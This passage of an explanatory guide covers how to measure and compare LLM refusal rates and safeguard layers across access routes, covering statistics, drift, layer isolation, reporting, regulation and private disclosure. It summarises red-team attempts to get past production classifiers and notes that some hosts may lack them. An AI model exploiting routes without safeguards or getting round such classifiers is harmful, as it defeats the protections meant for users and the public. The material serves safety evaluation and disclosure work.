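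The analysis should therefore start by averaging the responses to each prompt. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines its rate of unsafe responses this way, averaging within each prompt and then across prompts. When it judges only final answers, it also reports how often the model gave one, because a missing answer isn't a successful refusal. Reporting this matters on routes where requests sometimes time out.

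To test whether two routes differ, the tester can then do the following:

1. For each prompt, subtract its refusal rate on route B from its rate on route A.
2. Average these differences over all prompts.
3. Reverse the sign of each prompt's difference or leave it alone, at random, and calculate the average again. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

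This works because, if the routes are identical, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose a test with six prompts gives differences of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. There are 16 ways to assign signs to the four nonzero differences. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, give an average as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, however many times the tester sent each prompt.

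Prompts can also be related. If a test disguises each of 50 harmful requests with four jailbreaks, the tester should reverse the signs for all four versions of a request together.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The number of prompts depends mostly on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. If the harmful-answer rates on two routes are p and q, the standard approximation for the number of independent prompts per route is

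n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Here a is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold, and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 2% and 5%, this gives about 585 prompts per route.

Comparing more routes requires more prompts. Five routes form ten pairs, and if the tester uses the 5% threshold for each pair, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40% if the comparisons were independent. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by ten, which raises a to 2.81 and the number of prompts to about 990.

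| Rates on the two routes | Prompts per route, one pair | Prompts per route, ten pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% and 60% | 170 | 290 |
| 10% and 20% | 195 | 335 |
| 2% and 5% | 585 | 990 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,315 | 3,925 |

These figures assume different prompts on each route. Using the same prompts on both usually requires fewer prompts. In the best case, every prompt that gets a harmful answer on the 2% route also gets one on the 5% route, and about 255 prompts are enough. The tester can't know this in advance, so it is safer to plan for 585.

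Judge errors further increase the number of prompts needed. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. True rates of 2% and 5% would then measure as about 4.7% and 7.4%. Because the gap is narrower and both rates are higher, the tester needs about 1,300 prompts per route instead of 585. Correcting the judge's mistakes by hand may take less effort than doubling the size of the test.

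#### When no harmful answers appear

A model may still give harmful answers even if a test finds none. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of finding none in 300 independent prompts is (1 − p) to the power of 300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same limit.

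The 300 prompts must be independent. If the tester instead sent 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt always got the same response, the limit would be nearly 10%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so testing 300 plain requests for malware provides little evidence about disguised ones.

#### The worst of several routes

A tester who reports the highest rate of harmful answers among several routes will tend to overstate that route's true rate. Suppose five routes each give harmful answers to 3% of prompts, and the tester sends a different set of 300 prompts through each. By chance, the highest of the five measured rates will average about 4%. The tester should retest the route that looked worst with new prompts and report the new rate beside the old one.

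### Showing that two routes do not differ

Companies and testers who want to show that a model's safeguards are the same on two routes can use an *equivalence test*, which assumes that the routes differ by at least a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. A p-value above 0.05 from an ordinary test for a difference is not enough, because a small test gives that result for all but the largest differences.

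The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. After the test, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the routes. If the whole interval lies within the margin, they can treat the routes as equivalent, with a 5% risk of error. With a margin of 3 percentage points, an interval from −1 to +2 passes, but one from −1 to +5 fails, even though it includes zero and an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference.

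Showing that two routes are equivalent often takes more prompts than detecting a difference between them. If both routes give harmful answers to 5% of prompts, the tester needs about 900 independent prompts per route for an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 3 percentage points. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the tester needs about 8,100 per route.

Among the 15 models in Kadadekar's study, batching changed labels about as often whichever safety-training method the developer had used. The group averages were within 0.28 percentage points of each other, well inside a margin of 3 points. But with only 15 models the estimate was very uncertain, so Kadadekar reports "no detectable association" and doesn't claim equivalence.

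Another of Kadadekar's experiments tested whether the other requests in a batch affect refusals. It found no overall effect, but could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 labels that changed, 28 changed in the unsafe direction. This looks like strong evidence of a small effect, although the 31 changes came from three versions of the experiment, so a prompt whose label changed in all three would count three times.

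An average can also hide differences that cancel out. The model may refuse more biology questions through one route and more hacking questions through the other, yet have the same overall refusal rate through both. Testers who claim that two routes are equivalent should state which kinds of request the claim covers and use enough prompts of each kind to support it.

### Drift over time

Safeguards can change while a test is under way. Donoher noticed the problem with Azure's filter in July 2025 and didn't return to it for a couple of weeks. By 18 August, the same prompt was getting through consistently, although Donoher hadn't changed the prompt or the model or filter settings. If the filter had still been blocking 60% of attempts, the chance of even five passes in a row would have been about 1%. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft has no public changelog for the filter and can adjust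 it without changing the API version.

This is one customer's report, without logs, but it illustrates how testing routes one after another can mislead. Someone who sent this prompt to Azure in July and to OpenAI's own API in August might have concluded that only Azure blocks it, even though Azure might also have been letting it through by August.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tested several models about every two weeks for months, asking them to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the articles in some rounds but not in others, GPT-5 did so with 62, and DeepSeek with 7 in English. These counts don't separate drift from random variation, because the researchers sent each request only once per round. In mid-August, they also began retrying some refused articles in shortened form, which may account for part of GPT-4.1's inconsistency.

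Drift is hard to tell from chance when a test sends only one request per article. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policy in response to outside pressure. But they had only about ten articles per topic, so the rise amounts to roughly four more refusals. Even if four articles changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

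The evidence about abortion is better, because the researchers repeated those requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in three earlier rounds, but refused it in 75 of the 100 repeats. If the refusal rate had always been 75%, the chance of no refusals in three rounds would have been under 2%, so refusals probably did become more common. Repeating the request 100 times before the change as well would have settled the question.

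A tester comparing routes can look for changes made during the test by choosing a few prompts that sometimes get refusals, along with some harmless ones, sending them many times through every route at the start, middle and end, and plotting the results for each round. If all the routes change on the same day, the developer has probably updated something they share, and the comparison between them may still be valid. If only one changes, the tester should report its results from before and after that date separately, because an average would combine two configurations and describe behavior the route may never have had.

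## Finding the cause of a difference and reporting it

A tester who has found a real difference between two routes to the same model still has to identify the layer that causes it. A missing classifier and a carelessly written system prompt can produce the same refusal rate, but different companies have to fix them.

### Changing one layer at a time

The most reliable method is to compare routes that differ in only one layer. The tester can compare one host with its filter on and off, the same weights on two hosts, or a developer's API with and without a wrapper's instructions. Results from two hosts are the hardest to interpret because the hosts may differ in filter, chat template and compression at once.

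Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a comparison that isolates the instructions. Anthropic sent harmful prompts in seven languages to the model through its API with no system prompt, and through its consumer app, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt. It turned off the separate production safeguards, such as the classifiers, on both routes. The table gives the share of prompts that got no harmful help:

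| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1's share of harmful answers was 5.33% on the API and 0.47% in the app. Anthropic attributes the difference to the safety instructions in the app's system prompt. The model refused slightly more harmless requests in the app (0.34%) than on the API (none). It handled 84% of longer conversations about child safety appropriately throughout on the API, and 100% in the app.

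The route also changes the ranking. Fable 5.1 is the worst of the four models on the API, but almost ties for best in the app. Two careful testers using different routes could therefore disagree about whether Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5. Companies that build products on the API don't get the app's instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to write their own.

Filters are easier to isolate, because a tester can save a set of responses and work out what each filter setting would have blocked. Hu and colleagues did this for Microsoft's filter with 1,250 conversations. With no filter, users would have seen 46 harmful responses. Screening only the input left 16, screening only the response left 30, and screening both left 12. Random variation in the model's answers can't explain these differences, because every setting was tested on the same responses.

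One layer can also hide the effect of another, as it does in these counts. The input filter stopped 30 harmful responses and the response filter stopped 16, but together they stopped only 34, so 12 must have triggered both. If a tester starts with both filters on and turns off the response filter, harmful responses rise only from 12 to 16. The tester might conclude that this filter does very little, although it stops 16 when it works alone. If possible, the tester should try every combination of the layers.

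Customers often can't turn a host's filter off completely, but changing its threshold can still help show whether it causes refusals. If the refusal rate changes with the threshold, the filter causes at least some of the refusals. If the rate stays the same, the filter may still be the cause, because it may block the refused prompts at every available setting.

A wrapper's maker can easily test the API with and without the wrapper's instructions. Outsiders rarely have the instructions, so they can only measure the combined effect of everything the wrapper adds.

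### Clues in the response

Error codes and filter annotations are usually the best clues, because some name the category that triggered a block. If nearly all the extra refusals on one route come with the host's filter code, the host's filter is very likely the cause.

An answer that stops partway through suggests that an output filter stopped it, since an input filter acts before the model writes anything. The tester should first rule out a length limit, which cuts off all long answers after about the same number of tokens.

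Response times can also help identify the cause. Blocks by an input filter may arrive faster than the model's own refusals, while rewriting a flagged response takes extra time. In one of Hu and colleagues' setups, rewriting took 0.47 seconds on average when small classifiers chose the kind of rewrite, and 13.8 seconds when a language model chose it.

But timing alone is weak evidence. Calls to Microsoft's filter took about 1 to 2 seconds on average, and most of this was network delay, so a slow connection could look like an extra layer. The tester should compare the times with those of harmless requests of similar length, sent from the same computer during the same hours.

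Short refusals that repeat a stock phrase on only one route may come from a layer that rewrites the main model's responses. Hu and colleagues read 72 refusals that a rewriting model had composed for particular prompts. The refusals averaged 61 words, compared with 326 for the responses they replaced, and 39% contained the phrase "violates our policy". A user would probably assume that the main model had written them.

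### An invented example

In this invented example, a tester has 200 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks and 200 harmless prompts that resemble them. The tester sends each prompt five times through four routes to a fictional Model M. Host 1 appears twice, with its own filter on and off. Host 2 has no filter of its own and doesn't document whether it runs the developer's classifiers. The first four columns of figures are for the cyberattack prompts:

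| Route | Stopped with the developer's refusal marker | Stopped with the host's filter code | Refused in prose | All refusals | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's API | 55% | No host filter | 35% | 90% | 4% |
| Host 1, filter on | 54% | 2% | 35% | 91% | 5% |
| Host 1, filter off | 55% | 0% | 34% | 89% | 4% |
| Host 2 | 0% | No host filter | 62% | 62% | 1% |

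Totals from different rounds on the same route differ by at most 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain Host 2's result. A fingerprint test and an equality test on harmless prompts show no sign that Host 2 runs a different model.

Turning off Host 1's filter changes the total by only 2 points, and the developer's API has a high refusal rate without that filter, so the filter isn't the cause. The remaining candidate is the developer's classifiers. Their marker appears on more than half of the requests on the other routes, but never on Host 2.

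The classifiers appear not to be blocking anything on Host 2. If Host 2 were running them and removing their marker, blocked requests would come back empty or as errors, but the tester got full answers.

The classifiers stop 55% of requests on the API, but the total share stopped or refused is only 28 points lower on Host 2, which lacks them. The model refuses 62% of the prompts on Host 2, so it would also have refused many of those the classifiers stop on the API. It refuses only 35% in prose on the API because the classifiers stop many requests before it can answer. The two layers overlap on about 27% of requests.

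This reasoning resembles how Cho and colleagues used overlapping network paths to locate censors, except that a safeguard layer often catches only some of the requests it should stop. The tester can check the conclusion by asking Host 2 to turn on the classifiers for one test account, then sending the same prompts again. The refusal rate should rise to about 90%. If it rises only to 75%, something else differs too.

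### When outside evidence cannot decide

The invented test shows that the classifiers don't stop requests on Host 2, but not why. Host 2 may never have installed them, or a fault may have disabled them. Or the tester's account may be exempt, which testing from a second account could help rule out.

Developers design some safeguards to be hard to detect from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how well the model helped with developing rival frontier models. In the original text, quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". A tester would have seen only weaker answers, which compression or a lower reasoning setting could also have caused. Anthropic updated the description two days after the release. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the safeguard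 had changed. Flagged requests now went to an Opus model, and a tester can detect this rerouting.

To settle such cases, the host or developer would have to disclose:

- which layers processed a given request, and what each one decided
- the version of each classifier and filter, and when it last changed
- whether the account's status or history affected the result
- the precision of the weights, the chat template and any added instructions

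The tester can make the cause easier to find by sending the company the identifiers of perhaps 20 requests that got different results on the two routes. The company can look up what happened to those requests without revealing its filter thresholds, which attackers could use.

Outsiders have few ways to verify the answer. Ansari examined four large providers and found that none offered API customers hardware-based proof of which model was running, although their clouds have the underlying technology. Tampering with evaluation reports could also go undetected. The tester therefore has to either trust the company or ask it to change one layer and then measure again.

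### What the report should state

Readers need enough information to tell which routes a result covers and to repeat the test. For the invented test, the report could include these entries:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Routes and operators | Developer's API, Host 1 and Host 2, each run by the company named |
| Region and account | Eastern United States; ordinary paid accounts with no special approval |
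| Model version | The identifier in the request and the one in the response |
| Dates | 2 to 13 November 2026, in five rounds |
| Filter settings | Defaults on all routes, plus Host 1 with its filter off |
| Instructions | No system prompt |
| Model settings | Temperature 1.0; default reasoning |
| Prompts | 200 about cyberattacks and 200 harmless ones, all in English |
| Draws per prompt | Five on each route |
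| Judge | One language model that didn't know the route; two people checked 200 responses |
| Variation on a single route | Up to 3 percentage points between rounds |
| Untested routes | The consumer app, a third cloud host and all wrappers |

An accurate summary of this test would be: "In November 2026, Model M refused or blocked 90% of our English cyberattack prompts through the developer's API and 62% through Host 2. We used default settings and no system prompt, and did not test the consumer app, the third host or any wrapper." A summary that said only "Model M refuses 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks" would be wrong for Host 2 and may be wrong for the app, which the tester did not test.

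The tester should be just as careful when describing the cause, and should report what they observed, such as "We found no sign of the developer's classifiers in 1,000 cyberattack requests through Host 2." Writing "Host 2 removed the classifiers" would accuse the company of something the test can't establish.

### What published evaluations report

Developers, government institutes and academic researchers seldom compare routes to the same model. These examples show which routes they used:

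| Evaluation | Access route | Compares routes to the same model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's harmful-request tests of Fable 5.1 | API and claude.ai, without production safeguards | Yes |
| Outside attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards | Not named | No |
| OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra | Not named | No |
| UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | A version OpenAI supplied before release | No |
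| *RefusalBench* | Anthropic's API, OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock | No |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | OpenRouter | No |

Anthropic's comparison comes closest to what a careful tester would want, but it leaves out the classifiers, so neither column shows the rate customers experience.

Anthropic reports that two outside companies tried to get past Fable 5.1's production safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs used over 6,700 prompts. Neither obtained a working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone. These tests were substantial, but Anthropic doesn't say which access route the testers used, so a Bedrock customer can't tell whether anyone tested the service they use.

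One of Anthropic's safety arguments depends on the access route. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than the weaker Opus 4.8, because its classifiers stopped the tested cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests "on most interfaces". The argument still holds on routes without the fallback to Opus 4.8, because the customer gets a refusal instead. But it would fail on a route without the classifiers, so it relies on Anthropic's promise that they apply to all traffic.

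OpenAI describes jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra by its own staff and outsiders, but doesn't say which access routes the testers used. It also says it monitors "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment for signs of misaligned behaviour. It is unclear whether this monitoring includes Bedrock.

Government institutes may choose their own hosts. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was looking for companies to host open-weight models for its evaluations. The center wanted accurate, validated service, which should reduce the risk of testing a badly compressed copy. But such a host may not have the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter elsewhere.

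### Official guidance and legal duties

The most relevant official guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* warns that providers may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities", and asks testers to record the provider, the model version, the settings and any known details of how the provider runs the model. It also asks them to state whether safeguards were on, run several trials per prompt, keep full logs and compare an automated judge's labels with human labels.

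However, the document is mainly about capability tests. It explicitly excludes safeguard testing, even automated tests of refusals. It advises testers to look for faults if their results differ substantially from published ones, but it doesn't ask them to try a second provider.

The network built on AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026 and opened for comment until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and apply only to automated benchmarks. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test later. A company could therefore follow this guidance and still test its safeguards through only one route.

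#### The EU code and US state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that test results also hold under real-world conditions.

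This requirement gives a regulator some basis for asking about access routes. If a developer tests only its own API but sells the model through three cloud hosts, the regulator could ask why the results should apply to the hosts' customers. Documentation showing that every route has the same safeguard layers might be enough to answer this. This is an interpretation, though, because the requirement is general and doesn't explicitly include a duty to test each route.

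California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so selling it through a cloud host should count, but it doesn't require a separate test for each host. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, though a missing classifier that hasn't harmed anyone probably wouldn't qualify.

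New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws mainly cover safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, not tests of particular access routes. An auditor could still ask for a list of routes and evidence that the promised safeguards work on each.

Developers' own frameworks may cover the hosts in general terms. Anthropic uses one framework to meet both California's law and the EU code. A tester can check Anthropic's separate promise about Covered Models on each host, but the promise isn't evidence that the safeguards work everywhere.

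#### Who is responsible for a gap

Legal responsibility is least clear when one company trains the model and another serves it. Ansari points out that the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk depends on the computation used to train a model, not on how companies later run it, and cites research arguing that the AI Act leaves responsibility for harms after deployment largely unresolved. Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area, so regulators know which company to ask about the model, but they may find it harder to decide who is responsible when a classifier fails on another company's servers in Frankfurt.

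A tester can start by reporting the difference to whoever controls the layer that causes it. If the developer operates the route, it can fix its own classifiers. If a cloud host operates it, the developer may have promised safeguards that the host has to run, so the tester should contact both. A customer who loosens a host's filter is responsible for that choice, and a wrapper's maker is responsible for the instructions the wrapper adds.

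When a model's weights are published, a host that adds no filter may not have broken any promise, and the developer may have no power to make it add one. The tester can still report the missing filter, but should describe it as the host's choice, not as a failure of the developer's safeguards.

### Telling the companies before publication

A public report that a route lacks safeguards could lead attackers to use it, so the tester should first tell the companies privately, preferably through their security contacts. The message should include the route, dates, account type, model version, results and some request identifiers. The tester should send only the prompts needed to reproduce the problem, through a secure channel, and restrict access to any harmful responses.

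If several hosts share the missing safeguard, the others may have the same gap. The tester should contact all of them before publishing, even if the test covered only one. The developer can help because it knows which companies serve the model and can check them faster than an outsider.

There is no standard deadline for fixing AI safeguards. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix them. A company may be able to turn on a missing classifier in much less time, while retraining a model could take longer. The tester should agree on a deadline with the company early and move it up if there are signs that people are already misusing the route.

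After the company reports a fix, the tester should send the original prompts again, along with new ones, in case the company has blocked only the examples it received. The tester should also resend the harmless prompts, because a hurried fix may block legitimate requests. In the invented example, a fix that raised Host 2's refusals to 90% would create a new problem if it also made the host refuse 40% of harmless prompts.

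The published report can then give the route, the missing layer, the refusal rates before and after the fix, and the dates. It doesn't need to include harmful answers or the prompts that produced them. If the company misses the deadline, the tester has to choose between exposing an unprotected route and leaving customers unaware that a safeguard is missing. One compromise is to publish the finding without naming the route, and give the name to a government institute and to customers who depend on the missing safeguard.
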